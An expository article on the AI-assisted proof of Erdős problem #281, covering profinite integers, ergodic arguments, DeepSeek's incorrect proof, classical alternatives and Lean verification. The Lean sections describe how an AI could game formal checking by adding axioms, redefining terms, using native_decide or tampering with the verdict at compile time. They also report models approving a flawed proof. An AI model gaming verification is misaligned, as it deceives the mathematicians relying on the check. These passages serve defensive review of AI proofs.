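A single profinite integer has measure 0, since for every n it lies in a class of measure 1/n. The set of ordinary integers is countable, so it has measure 0 too. A set can therefore fill most of the space without containing any ordinary integers, so its measure alone doesn't answer a question about them.

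The opposite mismatch also occurs. The numbers n! + n, which begin 2, 4, 9, 28, 125, have density 0, but every congruence class contains some of them. For any modulus m, n! is a multiple of m once n is at least m, so n! + n leaves the same remainder as n when divided by m. The closure of this set, meaning all the profinite integers that are congruent to some member of the set for each modulus, is therefore the whole space and has measure 1. *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure* (Demangos and Longhi, 2020) gives an exact condition for the density of a set to equal the measure of its closure.

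### Measure survives the limit

Take a residue choice a, with classes a_1 (mod n_1), a_2 (mod n_2) and so on. Let C_k(a) be the set of profinite integers that lie in none of the first k classes.

The measure of C_k(a) equals d_k(a), the uncovered density at stage k, because C_k(a) consists of finitely many classes modulo the least common multiple of the first k moduli, and each class's measure equals its density.

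As k grows, the sets C_k(a) shrink towards C(a), the set of profinite integers in none of the classes, and d_k(a) tends to the measure of C(a). To prove this limit, we can split the covered part of the space into disjoint pieces: what the first class covers, what the second adds, and so on. The measures of the first k pieces add up to 1 − d_k(a), and the measures of all the pieces add up to 1 minus the measure of C(a). As k grows, the first sum tends to the second.

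The same argument for ordinary integers and density would fail at the last sum, so the powers of 4 can leave no ordinary integers even though the density stays above 2/3 at every stage. In the profinite integers, the set C(a) for that choice has measure about 0.66669, although it contains no ordinary integers.

### Shifting the uncovered set

The proof next shows that, under the hypothesis of #281, C(a) has measure 0 for every residue choice a. If C(a) had positive measure δ for some a, another choice would leave too many ordinary integers uncovered for the hypothesis to hold.

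For a profinite integer x, let S_N(x) be the share of x + 1, x + 2, ..., x + N that lie in C(a). For a fixed n, the set of x for which x + n lies in C(a) is a shifted copy of C(a), so it also has measure δ. The average of S_N(x) over all x is therefore exactly δ for every N.

An average of δ means that for each N some x has S_N(x) ≥ δ, but that x may depend on N. The proof needs a single starting point x whose share S_N(x) does not tend to 0 as N grows.

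Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931, provides one. The theorem states that if a map preserves measure, as the map sending x to x + 1 does here, the share S_N(x) converges to a limit for almost every x, meaning all x outside a set of measure 0. If the map is also ergodic, meaning that every set it leaves unchanged has measure 0 or 1, that limit is δ for almost every x.

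To show that adding 1 is ergodic, suppose it leaves a set E of measure p unchanged. Adding 1 moves each class mod n onto the next, so E takes up the same fraction of every class mod n, and that fraction must be p. This holds for every n, so E also takes up a fraction p of any set built from finitely many classes. Such sets can approximate E as closely as we like, so the same rule applied to E itself gives p = p², and p is 0 or 1.

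So for almost every x, the positive integers n with x + n in C(a) have density δ. These integers are the uncovered set of another residue choice. By definition, x + n is in C(a) exactly when, for every i,

x + n is not in a_i (mod n_i),

which is the same as

n is not in a_i − x (mod n_i).

Let a'_i = a_i − x. Although x may not be an ordinary integer, it has an ordinary remainder modulo n_i, so a'_i (mod n_i) is an ordinary congruence class. The a'_i are therefore a valid residue choice, and the positive integers they leave uncovered have density δ. This contradicts the hypothesis that every residue choice leaves density 0, so C(a) must have measure 0.

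Notice that the contradiction comes from a', not from a. If the hypothesis covered only the choice a, the proof wouldn't work.

### A simpler way to find the shift

Birkhoff's theorem is stronger than the problem requires. A positive *upper* density already contradicts the hypothesis, so it is enough to find an x for which S_N(x) is at least some fixed positive constant for infinitely many N.

The reverse Fatou lemma does this in one line. It states that, for functions that never exceed 1, the average of the limsup is at least the limsup of the averages. Applied to S_N, it shows that the limsup of S_N(x), averaged over all x, is at least δ, so the limsup itself is at least δ for some x. That limsup is the upper density of the uncovered set for a'. The reverse lemma follows from applying the usual Fatou lemma, which is about the liminf, to 1 − S_N, the share of steps that land outside C(a).

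One can also prove this directly. *Ergodic theory and arithmetic progressions* (Goh, 2020) does so by adapting a proof from a blog post by Tao. For each N, call x good if S_N(x) ≥ δ/2. The set of good x has measure at least δ/2, because otherwise the good x would contribute less than δ/2 to the average and the rest at most δ/2, so the average would be less than δ.

This holds for every N, so for each M, the set of x that are good for at least one N ≥ M has measure at least δ/2. These sets shrink as M grows, and the measure of their intersection is the limit of their measures, so it is also at least δ/2. Each x in the intersection is good for infinitely many N and gives a choice a' whose uncovered set has upper density at least δ/2, though any positive upper density would be enough.

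Birkhoff's theorem is heavier, but it gives an uncovered set with a true density of δ, so the set's lower density is also δ. The proof therefore still works if we assume only that every residue choice leaves an uncovered set of *lower* density 0. The reverse Fatou lemma and Goh's argument don't give this version, because they control only the upper density.

### The powers of 4 again

The shift is easy to see in the earlier example, where n_i = 4^i and the a_i run through 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on.

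An ordinary shift doesn't help. If x is 1,000, say, the numbers a_i − 1,000 still run through all the integers, so the new choice covers everything too. We need an x from outside the ordinary integers, and a convenient one is

x = 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + …

As an ordinary sum this is infinite, but it has a definite remainder for every power of 4, since all later terms are multiples of that power. The remainders are 1 (mod 4), 5 (mod 16), 21 (mod 64) and so on. Its remainders for odd moduli make no difference here, and we can set them all to 0. Subtracting x gives the new classes:

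| Modulus | Old residue a_i | Remainder of x | New residue a_i − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 64 | −1 | 21 | 42 |
| 256 | 2 | 85 | 173 |
| 1,024 | −2 | 341 | 681 |
| 4,096 | 3 | 1,365 | 2,734 |

The old classes eventually cover every integer. The new ones leave 68 of the first 100 positive integers uncovered, 668 of the first 1,000 and 6,668 of the first 10,000. The uncovered set has density about 0.66669, which is the measure of C(a).

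The new classes have the same moduli as the old ones, but the smallest positive number in each is about two thirds of the modulus. Classes with a huge modulus therefore contain no small numbers. With the old residues, such classes covered the small numbers one at a time.

The powers of 4 don't satisfy the hypothesis of #281. For moduli that do, the same construction would produce a choice of residues that contradicts the hypothesis.

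Araújo (2026), in *Sarnak's Program for Erdős Sieves. Part I*, studies when density and measure agree for pairwise coprime moduli. If the classes have finite total density, the uncovered set has the expected density exactly when the sieve has "weak light tails", meaning that the upper density of the integers covered by later classes but not by the first L tends to 0 as L grows. For example, the squarefree numbers, which are the integers left after removing 0 (mod p²) for every prime p, have the expected density of 6/π², or about 0.608.

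Araújo's theorem doesn't apply to powers of 4, which aren't coprime, but the same test explains the example. With the old residues, the classes after the first L add more than two thirds of the integers for every L, while with the new residues they add at most 1/(3 · 4^L) of them.

### From each choice to all choices

The proof has now shown that for every residue choice a, the densities d_k(a) fall to the measure of C(a), which is 0. This convergence is pointwise, but #281 requires uniform convergence.

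Uniform convergence follows from Dini's theorem, a result from nineteenth-century analysis. By this theorem, if continuous functions on a compact space decrease at each point towards a continuous limit, they converge uniformly. Here the points of the space are the residue choices, and two choices are close if they agree on many of their first residues. Each d_k is continuous because it depends only on the first k residues. The limit is also continuous because it is 0 everywhere.

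The space of residue choices is compact because each a_i has only n_i possible values. Any infinite sequence of choices has a subsequence in which the value at each position eventually stops changing, and these final values form another residue choice. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 don't have this property, because a sequence of them can converge to 1, which isn't in the set. This is why the powers x^k from the earlier example could tend to 0 at every point without doing so uniformly.

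You can also prove this step without Dini's theorem. Suppose the conclusion fails for some ε. Then for every k there is a bad list, a choice of the first k residues that leaves a set of density at least ε uncovered. Shortening a bad list gives another bad list, since removing classes cannot reduce the uncovered density.

There are only n_1 possible values for a_1, so at least one of them begins bad lists of every length. Once such a value is fixed, some value of a_2 follows it in bad lists of every length. Fixing that a_2 and continuing in the same way gives an infinite residue choice a with d_k(a) ≥ ε for every k.

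Mathematicians usually phrase this argument with nested compact sets. Let F_k be the set of residue choices a with d_k(a) ≥ ε. Each F_k is closed and non-empty and contains F_(k+1), and in a compact space such sets always have a point in common. Tao uses the same property of compact spaces in *The Ergodic and Combinatorial Approaches to Szemerédi's Theorem* to find minimal subsystems of a dynamical system.

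The nested-sets version proves the contrapositive by constructing a counterexample to the hypothesis. If the conclusion of #281 fails for ε, compactness gives a choice a that leaves density at least ε uncovered at every stage. Then C(a) has measure at least ε, and a suitable shift gives a choice a' whose *final* uncovered set has density at least ε. So the hypothesis fails.

DeepSeek's incorrect proof of #281 got the first part of this argument right, using the same sets F_k to find a choice a that is bad at every stage. GPT-5.2 Pro fills the gap that followed in DeepSeek's proof by using Haar measure and shifting from a to a'.

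### No formula for k

The proof shows that a suitable k exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that every k fails. It gives no formula for k and no upper bound on its size.

No formula for k in terms of ε alone works for every list of moduli. Suppose the list begins 4, 16, 64 and so on up to 4^K, then continues with every integer above 4^K. This list satisfies the hypothesis because it includes every prime above 4^K, and the reciprocals of those primes add up to infinity. But the first K moduli leave more than two thirds of the integers uncovered, whatever residues are chosen. For ε = 1/2, k must therefore be larger than K, and K can be arbitrarily large.

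For a given list of moduli, you could find k by brute force. At each stage there are finitely many residue choices, and you can compute the density that each one leaves uncovered. The theorem guarantees that this search ends, although it may take a long time. If the moduli are all the integers from 2 upwards and ε is 0.2, the search ends at k = 12, where there are 13!, or about 6.2 billion, choices to check.

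Ergodic proofs often have this drawback. Goh describes the same trade-off for Szemerédi's theorem, which states that every set of positive integers with positive upper density contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. Ergodic theory gives a much shorter proof than Szemerédi's original one, but it is non-constructive. Timothy Gowers later used Fourier analysis to get much better bounds on how far you need to look to find a progression.

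### The Furstenberg correspondence principle

Hillel Furstenberg published the short ergodic proof of Szemerédi's theorem in 1977. He introduced what is now called the Furstenberg correspondence principle to connect sets of integers with ergodic theory. Moreira (2021), in *Ergodic Ramsey Theory*, calls it the main interface between the two subjects.

Goh works out the details, starting with a set A of non-negative integers that has positive upper density. A is written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in position n if n is in A. The points of the new space are all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and the map deletes the first symbol of a string and moves the rest one place left. Goh then constructs a measure that this map preserves. The measure of the set of strings with a given opening pattern reflects how often that pattern occurs in A. In particular, the strings that begin with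 1 have positive measure.

For any number of terms k, Furstenberg's recurrence theorem now gives a step length r for which a positive share of strings have a 1 in positions 0, r, 2r, ..., (k − 1)r. A must then contain a k-term progression with step r, because the measure reflects the patterns in A.

Tao explains the benefit of such a translation with a related problem about colouring the integers. The translation moves the problem from number theory to abstract topology, but it gives you a compact space to work with.

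According to Okonkwo, Tao described the proof of #281 as a variant of Furstenberg's principle that relies more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem than usual. Furstenberg has to build a new measure for each set A, whereas the proof of #281 uses the profinite integers and their Haar measure for every list of moduli. Furstenberg also starts with a set of integers that has positive density and obtains a set of positive measure. The crucial step in #281 goes the other way, from the positive measure of C(a) to a set of integers with positive density, and Birkhoff's theorem makes that step possible.

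Goh also needs a step in this direction when he proves that Szemerédi's theorem implies Furstenberg's recurrence theorem. He uses the argument with the good x to turn a set of positive measure into sets of integers with positive upper density.

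## Checking the proof: people, other models and Lean

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof depends on shifting a set of profinite integers so that it contains many ordinary integers. When Somani posted the proof, he singled out this step and asked readers to check that a set of positive measure must have a shift with positive upper density. This was a sensible step to check, because the compactness argument is routine and the rest is mostly keeping track of remainders.

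### Which way Fatou's lemma points

Some readers used AI models to check the proof. According to Okonkwo, Gemini 3 Pro judged it correct, and one researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro on it repeatedly. Those runs reported a single gap, in the second step, and suggested avoiding it with Fatou's lemma. Tao objected that the suggestion used the lemma in the wrong direction. He had just taught graduate measure theory and had seen the same mistake many times.

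Fatou's lemma applies to sequences of nonnegative functions. Taking the liminf at each point and then averaging over the space never gives a larger result than averaging each function first and then taking the liminf of those averages. *Ergodic theory*, a set of lecture notes, uses the lemma to show that the limit in Birkhoff's theorem is, on average, no larger than the original function.

The reverse fails for a sequence of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the odd-numbered ones are 1 on the left half and 0 on the right, and the even-numbered ones are the other way round. Each function has average 1/2, but at every point the values keep switching between 0 and 1, so the liminf is 0 everywhere. The reversed lemma would wrongly imply that the liminf is at least 1/2 somewhere.

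In the proof of #281, the function is S_N(x), the share of x + 1, …, x + N that lands in the uncovered set C(a). Its average over all x is δ for every N. Fatou's lemma shows only that the liminf of S_N averages *at most* δ, which would still be true if the liminf were 0 everywhere. However, the proof needs an x for which the share is often large.

A closer reading showed that the suggestion works, because it applies the lemma to the share of steps that land in the *covered* set, which amounts to using the reverse Fatou lemma. If δ is 0.3, for example, the covered share averages 0.7, so for some x it keeps returning to about 0.7 or lower, and the uncovered share keeps returning to about 0.3 or higher.

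Okonkwo calls this a near-miss, which seems too strong because the dispute was about a proposed repair. The original argument used Birkhoff's theorem and didn't need the lemma. Still, the dispute shows that a short remark such as "use Fatou" settles little, because it can describe either a correct argument or a common student error.

### Tao's combinatorial version

After reading the proof, Tao translated it from ergodic theory into combinatorics, using the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality in place of Birkhoff's theorem. He then went through the derivation again and found that the argument held.

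The maximal inequality limits how often a set that is rare overall can be common locally. Tao's *Lecture Notes 3 for 247A* starts with averages over balls in ordinary space. On the integers, stretches x + 1, …, x + N of any length can replace the balls. An integer x is a bad start for a set B if B makes up at least a share λ of one of the stretches after x. If B has density η, the inequality bounds the density of bad starts by η/λ.

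For a periodic set B, you can prove this by moving along the number line. At the first bad start x, you mark a stretch x + 1, …, x + N in which B has a share of at least λ. You then look for the next bad start at or after x + N and repeat. The marked stretches don't overlap, and each step from x to x + N passes at most N bad starts. So there are no more bad starts than marked integers, and B contains at least a share λ of the marked integers.

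The swap makes sense because maximal inequalities are also a standard way to prove Birkhoff's theorem. *Ergodic theorem*, lecture notes from the University of Manchester, does this by contradiction. Suppose that, at almost every point, the running averages of a function f rise above its mean by at least 1/k at some time. The maximal ergodic theorem then implies that f minus its mean minus 1/k has an average of at least 0, which is a contradiction because that average is −1/k.

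One such translation for #281 starts with a residue choice a whose uncovered densities d_k(a) fall to a positive limit δ. Let U_k be the set of ordinary integers uncovered at stage k. The aim is to find another residue choice whose *final* uncovered set doesn't have density 0.

1. Choose a stage K at which d_K(a) is at most δ + δ/8. For any later stage k, let B_k be the set of integers that the classes after the K-th remove from U_K. Its density is at most δ/8.

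2. Apply the maximal inequality to B_k with λ = δ/4. Bad starts have density at most 1/2, so there is a good start x_k. After x_k, B_k takes up less than δ/4 of every stretch, short or long.

3. The set U_K repeats and has density at least δ. So there is a length N_0 such that U_K makes up at least 3δ/4 of every stretch of length N_0 or more, wherever the stretch begins. After x_k, subtracting B_k still leaves more than δ/2 in U_k.

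4. Subtract x_k from every residue. At stage k, the new choice leaves more than δ/2 of the integers 1, …, N uncovered for every N ≥ N_0.

5. Do this for every k > K. By compactness, some subsequence of these choices settles down at each position, and the values it settles on form a residue choice a'. At any stage m, a' has the same first m residues as one of the shifted choices from a later stage, so it leaves more than δ/2 of 1, …, N uncovered. Since 1, …, N is a finite set, this remains true after all the classes.

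The final uncovered set for a' therefore has lower density at least δ/2, which contradicts the hypothesis of #281.

The delicate point in the third step is that N_0 depends on K but not on k. If N_0 grew with k, the fifth step would fail, because for any fixed N we would know nothing about the integers from 1 to N once k was large enough. In the powers of 4 example, later classes remove every integer in the first stretch after 0, so 0 is a bad start. The maximal inequality guarantees that at most half of all integers are bad starts.

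A derivation like this is stronger evidence than a careful reading, because rewriting the proof in terms of finite stretches forces you to say which number depends on which. A reader can accept a plausible sentence without noticing that it exchanges two limits. The derivation also gives a second proof of the theorem, so #281 would be true even if the model's text contained an error.

### A wrong proof that looked the same

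DeepSeek's answer to the same prompt shows what kind of mistake this guards against. Its compactness argument correctly finds a residue choice whose uncovered sets U_1, U_2, U_3, … all have density at least ε. Then comes the false line. Because these sets are periodic and each contains the next, DeepSeek concluded that

density of (U_1 ∩ U_2 ∩ U_3 ∩ …) = lim d_k ≥ ε.

This would contradict the hypothesis. But for nested sets, only the opposite inequality follows, that the intersection has upper density *at most* lim d_k.

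One reader used powers of 6 to refute the line. Let U_k contain the integers whose remainder on division by 6^n is at least 2^n, for every n from 1 to k. The condition for n = 1 removes the integers with remainder 0 or 1 on division by 6, and the condition for n = 2 removes those with remainder 0, 1, 2 or 3 on division by 36. The sets are periodic, and each contains the next.

| k | Density of U_k |
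|---|---|
| 1 | 4/6 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 | 22/36 ≈ 0.611 |
| 3 | 130/216 ≈ 0.602 |
| 4 | 774/1,296 ≈ 0.597 |
| 5 | 4,634/7,776 ≈ 0.596 |

Step n removes at most 2^n/6^n = 1/3^n of the integers, and 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the densities never fall below 1/2. Another reader gave an approximate lower bound of 0.56, and the true limit is about 0.595.

Yet no positive integer is in all the sets. Take 100, for example. Since 2^7 = 128, the seventh step removes every integer with a remainder below 128 on division by 6^7, and the remainder of 100 is 100. The same happens to any positive integer m as soon as 2^n is larger than m. (The reader called the intersection empty, which isn't quite right, since −1 survives every step. This makes no difference to natural density, which counts only positive integers.)

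The example removes 2^n classes for the modulus 6^n, whereas #281 allows only one class per modulus. DeepSeek's line still fails, because its only justification is that the sets are periodic and nested. The powers of 4 also give a counterexample, with one class per modulus.

Claude Opus called DeepSeek's proof equivalent to GPT-5.2 Pro's, probably because the two look alike in outline, with the same opening, the same answer and a contradiction at the end. A human reader who knew no ergodic theory found DeepSeek's version easier to follow, but it is easier because it leaves out the hard part. Another reader pointed out that the whole problem would be a fairly trivial exercise if DeepSeek's lemma were true, which is a good reason to be suspicious of short proofs of open problems.

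The approvals from Gemini 3 Pro and from repeated runs of GPT-5.2 Pro are weak evidence that the proof is correct. Running the same model many times doesn't give many independent opinions, since it may miss the same thing each time. A model's objections are more useful than its approval, because a person can check the line it objects to. One reader wrote down the powers of 6 in a few lines, and anyone can verify them.

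### The Lean version

With a Lean proof, people don't have to trust anyone's reading of the steps. Problem #281 has such a proof, made with Aristotle and Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models.

Aristotle is a system for writing Lean proofs, built by the start-up Harmonic. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a model trained for proof search, combined with tree search and a component that reasons informally. Tree search tries many possible next steps and spends more time on the promising ones. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Harmonic lets outsiders use it. Barreto had used it to check the proof of #728 earlier that January, according to Quanta Magazine.

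*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle failed on two research papers about Erdős problems after tens of hours. A different system, which splits a paper into many small statements, completed both. Its Lean proof for #1196 alone is 3,988 lines long.

A proof's length on paper is a poor guide to how hard it is to formalise. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but its Lean version has 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that this is mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. The proof of #281 is much easier to formalise because Haar measure and Fatou's lemma are already in Mathlib, and an author can use the Fatou argument instead of Birkhoff's theorem.

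*LeanMarathon* argues that a machine check matters most when an AI found the proof, because the argument can be wrong even when the prose is fluent. DeepSeek's answer supports this. To complete the proof in Lean, DeepSeek would have had to prove its line about the intersection, which is false.

However, a Lean proof doesn't show that the English proof it came from is correct. Aristotle can fill a gap in the original or prove the result a different way without anyone noticing.

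### Reading the formal statement

In outline, #281 can look like this in Lean:

```
theorem erdos_281 (n : ℕ → ℕ) (h_inc : StrictMono n)
    (h_gt : ∀ i, 1 < n i)
    (h_zero : ∀ a : ℕ → ℤ,
      HasDensity {x : ℤ | ∀ i, ¬ x ≡ a i [ZMOD (n i)]} 0) :
    ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ k : ℕ, ∀ a : ℕ → ℤ, ∃ d < ε,
      HasDensity {x : ℤ | ∀ i < k, ¬ x ≡ a i [ZMOD (n i)]} d
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ¬ means "not". The author has to define `HasDensity` earlier in the file. The hypotheses, in round brackets after the theorem's name, are that the moduli increase, that they are greater than 1, and that every residue choice a leaves an uncovered set of density 0. The conclusion comes after the colon following the last bracket. The proof would come after `:=`, and the kernel checks that part.

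The reader's job is to compare the hypotheses and the conclusion with the English problem. Small changes can make a great difference:

| Change | What the statement becomes |
|---|---|
| Put "for every a" before "there is a k" | True but weaker, since k may now depend on the residue choice |
| Use one fixed a in both the hypothesis and the conclusion | False, by the powers of 4 |
| Require the uncovered set to be empty, not just of density 0, in the hypothesis | True for no good reason, since no list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis |
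| Let ε be a natural number | Trivial, since ε is then at least 1 and a single class is enough |

The third change is the most dangerous because it makes the hypothesis impossible to satisfy. All the moduli are greater than 1, so the zero choice always leaves the integer 1 uncovered, and the uncovered set is never empty. Any conclusion, even a false one, then follows from the hypothesis, and Lean will accept the proof. Mathematicians call a theorem with an impossible hypothesis vacuous. A good safeguard is to also prove in Lean that at least one list of moduli, such as the primes, satisfies the hypothesis.

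Some discrepancies are harmless. For example, if the author forgot to require that the moduli exceed 1, the theorem would still be true and would also cover a few extra lists.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from calculus, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the formal version omits the condition that the set is nonempty, it is false. Another plausible-looking version is true but trivial, because it requires only that for each point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large, and x can be y itself. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements that a leading AI system produced differed from the original meaning in at least one way.

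AI developers warn their models about proofs that compile but have the wrong meaning. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) calls this the number one failure mode. It tells the model that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", meaning that if it can't prove an accurate statement, it should mark the gap with Lean's placeholder `sorry` rather than prove a statement that misrepresents the problem.

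### Axioms and other loopholes

The wiki warns that a formal proof may misstate the problem or add axioms. In Lean, anyone can declare the desired result to be an axiom and then "prove" the theorem in one line by citing it. Lean will accept this, because the theorem does follow from the axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, including any that were added this way.

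Adamczewski and Bloom describe less obvious loopholes. An AI could leave the theorem's wording alone but redefine a term in it. For example, redefining `HasDensity` in the statement above as a condition that every set meets would make the conclusion trivial. A debugging option turns off the kernel check, and the command `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler for a calculation, which is easier to exploit than the small kernel. Lean can also run arbitrary code while compiling a file, so a hostile submission could try to tamper with the verdict. Their checking program therefore compiles the file in isolation and compares the statement and every definition behind it with a trusted copy.

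The reliability of a trusted copy depends on the person who wrote or reviewed it. For 17 of the problems in their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom had no existing Lean statement, so they had software write them, and Bloom reviewed each one. Feng and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to decide whether a formally verified proof answers the intended question. They trace most of Aletheia's misreadings to conventions that Bloom's site explains but the model hadn't been given, such as which of two operations the word "convolution" refers to.

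Problem #124 shows that even a faithful copy may not be enough. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on it, and the system produced a complete Lean proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

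The trouble began with Erdős. According to the wiki, he stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, so that version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Aristotle had correctly proved this easier version. Comparing the Lean file with those two papers wouldn't have revealed the missing hypothesis, but comparing it with the third might have.

On Problem #367 earlier that month, Alexeev let Aristotle complete the Lean proof, which took two to three hours, but he wrote the final formal statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

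## The shorter proof from results of 1936 and 1966

Soon after Somani posted the model's proof, the forum user KoishiChan pointed out that the answer follows from two theorems in *Sequences*, a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. One is a result of C. A. Rogers. Tao traced the other to a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős.

Both theorems concern the zero choice, in which the covered integers are the multiples of the moduli. As before, d_k(a) is the density of the integers that a residue choice a leaves uncovered at stage k, and d_k(0) is this density for the zero choice.

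By Rogers' theorem, choosing zero for every residue leaves the largest possible density uncovered for any finite list of moduli, so d_k(a) ≤ d_k(0) for every a and every k.

By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the lower density of the set of all multiples of the moduli in an infinite list is the limit of the density of the multiples of the first k moduli, as k grows. The set left uncovered by the zero choice therefore has upper density equal to the limit of d_k(0).

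Under the hypothesis of Problem #281, every residue choice leaves density 0, including the zero choice. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, d_k(0) therefore tends to 0, so for any ε > 0, some k satisfies d_k(0) < ε. By Rogers' theorem, d_k(a) ≤ d_k(0) < ε for every residue choice a, as required.

The zero choice is the worst one at every stage, so a k that works for it works for every other choice. This gives the uniformity without a compactness argument.

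### Why the 1936 theorem isn't obvious

Let M be the set of all multiples of the moduli, M_k the multiples of the first k, and m_k the density of M_k, so m_k = 1 − d_k(0). Since M contains every M_k, its lower density is at least the limit of the m_k. The hard part is showing that the lower density is no larger than this limit.

The corresponding statement is false for other residue choices, as the powers of 4 show. The zero choice rules out that example, but irregularities can still occur. In 1934 Abram Besicovitch found a list of moduli whose multiples have no natural density, a result Erdős recalled many years later as a great surprise.

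You can build such a list from blocks of consecutive moduli, y + 1, y + 2, …, 2y. The multiples of these moduli are the integers with at least one divisor in the block. *Integers with a divisor in a given interval* (Ford, 2006) gives the history of their density. Besicovitch showed in 1934 that suitable values of y make the density as small as you like, and Erdős showed in 1935 that it tends to 0 as y grows. The decrease is very slow. Erdős showed in 1960 that the density behaves roughly like (log y)^(−0.086), and at that rate replacing y with y² lowers it by only about 6%.

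We choose a first block whose multiples have density below 1/8, a second block, much further out, whose multiples have density below 1/16, and so on. For every k, the multiples of the first k blocks together have density less than 1/4. We then count the covered integers up to N.

Every integer in a block is itself a modulus, so when N is the end of a block, the zero choice covers at least half of 1, …, N. When N is just before the next block, only moduli from the earlier blocks cover anything in 1, …, N, because later moduli are larger than N. The multiples of those earlier moduli form a repeating pattern of density less than 1/4, so they make up less than 1/4 of 1, …, N if the next block starts far enough out. The covered share therefore keeps moving between less than 1/4 and at least 1/2, so it has no limit.

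By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the low points of this swing approach the limit of the m_k, however high the share rises in between.

### A proof of the Davenport–Erdős theorem

One short proof uses random integers. It's impossible to pick a positive integer with all of them equally likely, but for any s > 1 you can pick n with probability

w(n) = (1/n^s) / ζ(s), where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

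The sum ζ(s) is finite for every s > 1 and grows without limit as s falls towards 1. For a set A, P_s(A) is the probability that the random integer belongs to A.

A multiple of n has the form nj, and 1/(nj)^s is 1/n^s times 1/j^s. So the random integer is a multiple of n with probability 1/n^s, a little less than the density 1/n. The powers of different primes in the random integer are independent, because by unique factorisation 1/n^s splits into a product with one factor for each prime.

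This means that P_s(M_k) is at most m_k. A prime power p^a divides the random integer with probability 1/p^(as), whereas the multiples of p^a have density 1/p^a. So the random integer tends to contain fewer prime factors than the densities would suggest, and removing prime factors from a number can never turn it into a multiple of one of the moduli. (To make the comparison exact, draw two exponents for each prime that divides one of the first k moduli, one from each distribution, in such a way that the first never exceeds the second.)

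For the moduli 4 and 6, whose multiples have density 1/3, the probability is

1/4^s + 1/6^s − 1/12^s.

It is about 0.083 for s = 2, 0.292 for s = 1.1 and 0.329 for s = 1.01.

Like Haar measure, and unlike density, these probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many disjoint sets. So P_s(M) is the limit of P_s(M_k) as k grows. Each P_s(M_k) is at most m_k, so if m is the limit of the m_k, then

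P_s(M) ≤ m for every s > 1.

The remaining step is to get from probability back to density. Since w(n) decreases as n grows, it is a sum of layers, where the N-th layer gives equal weight to each of 1, …, N and none to later numbers. P_s(M) is therefore a weighted average, over all N, of the share of 1, …, N that lies in M, and the weight on each share is N(w(N) − w(N+1)). As s falls towards 1, ζ(s) grows without limit, so the weight on any fixed N tends to 0.

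Suppose the lower density of M were larger than m. Then, for some η > 0, M would contain more than (m + η)N of the integers 1, …, N for every large N. For s close enough to 1, almost all the weight would fall on those N, so P_s(M) would be larger than m, which is impossible. The lower density of M is therefore at most m, and the theorem follows.

Davenport and Erdős also proved that M always has a logarithmic density, in which each integer n counts with weight 1/n, and that this equals the lower density. Erdős later asked whether a logarithmic density still exists if you remove other classes instead of the multiples, removing each class mod n_i only from n_i onwards. He thought the question looked difficult even with one class per modulus. So the 1936 theorem gave him only the case where every class is 0 mod n_i, and he had no way to extend it to the other choices without Rogers' theorem.

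### Proving Rogers' theorem

With two moduli, Rogers' theorem follows from how the classes overlap. For example, the densities of a class mod 4 and a class mod 6 add up to 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. If the two classes have an integer in common, they overlap in a whole class mod 12, which has density 1/12. The zero choice, 0 (mod 4) and 0 (mod 6), has this overlap, so it covers 5/12 − 1/12 = 1/3 of the integers and leaves 2/3 uncovered. The classes 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6) don't overlap, because one contains only even numbers and the other only odd ones, so they cover 5/12 and leave 7/12.

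This argument doesn't extend directly to longer lists. With three classes, you subtract the overlaps of pairs, then add back the overlap of all three, and choosing 0 for every class makes both as large as possible. The general proof avoids counting overlaps by moving the classes to 0 one prime at a time.

Let D be the least common multiple of the moduli. Whether a class contains an integer depends only on the integer's remainder mod D, so it's enough to count the D remainders. By the Chinese remainder theorem, you can replace a remainder mod D with its remainders for the prime powers that make up D. For D = 12 these are 4 and 3, so the twelve remainders fit in a table:

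| | 0 (mod 4) | 1 (mod 4) | 2 (mod 4) | 3 (mod 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mod 3) | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 (mod 3) | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 (mod 3) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Fixing the remainders for all primes except one, p, leaves a line, such as a row of the table if p is 2 or a column if p is 3. If the class a_i (mod n_i) conflicts with the fixed remainders, it contains nothing on that line. Otherwise, it contains exactly the positions that are a_i modulo the power of p in n_i.

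So every class that meets the line meets it in a class modulo a power of the same prime. If you replace each of these residues with 0, the classes become nested. For p = 2, the multiples of 8 lie inside the multiples of 4, which lie inside the even numbers. The union of nested classes is the largest one, and the original union already contained a class of that size, so moving the classes to 0 can't increase the number of positions they cover on the line.

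The same holds on every line. The fixed remainders determine which classes meet a line, and a change at the prime p doesn't affect them. Over all the lines together, the classes therefore cover no more of the D remainders than before.

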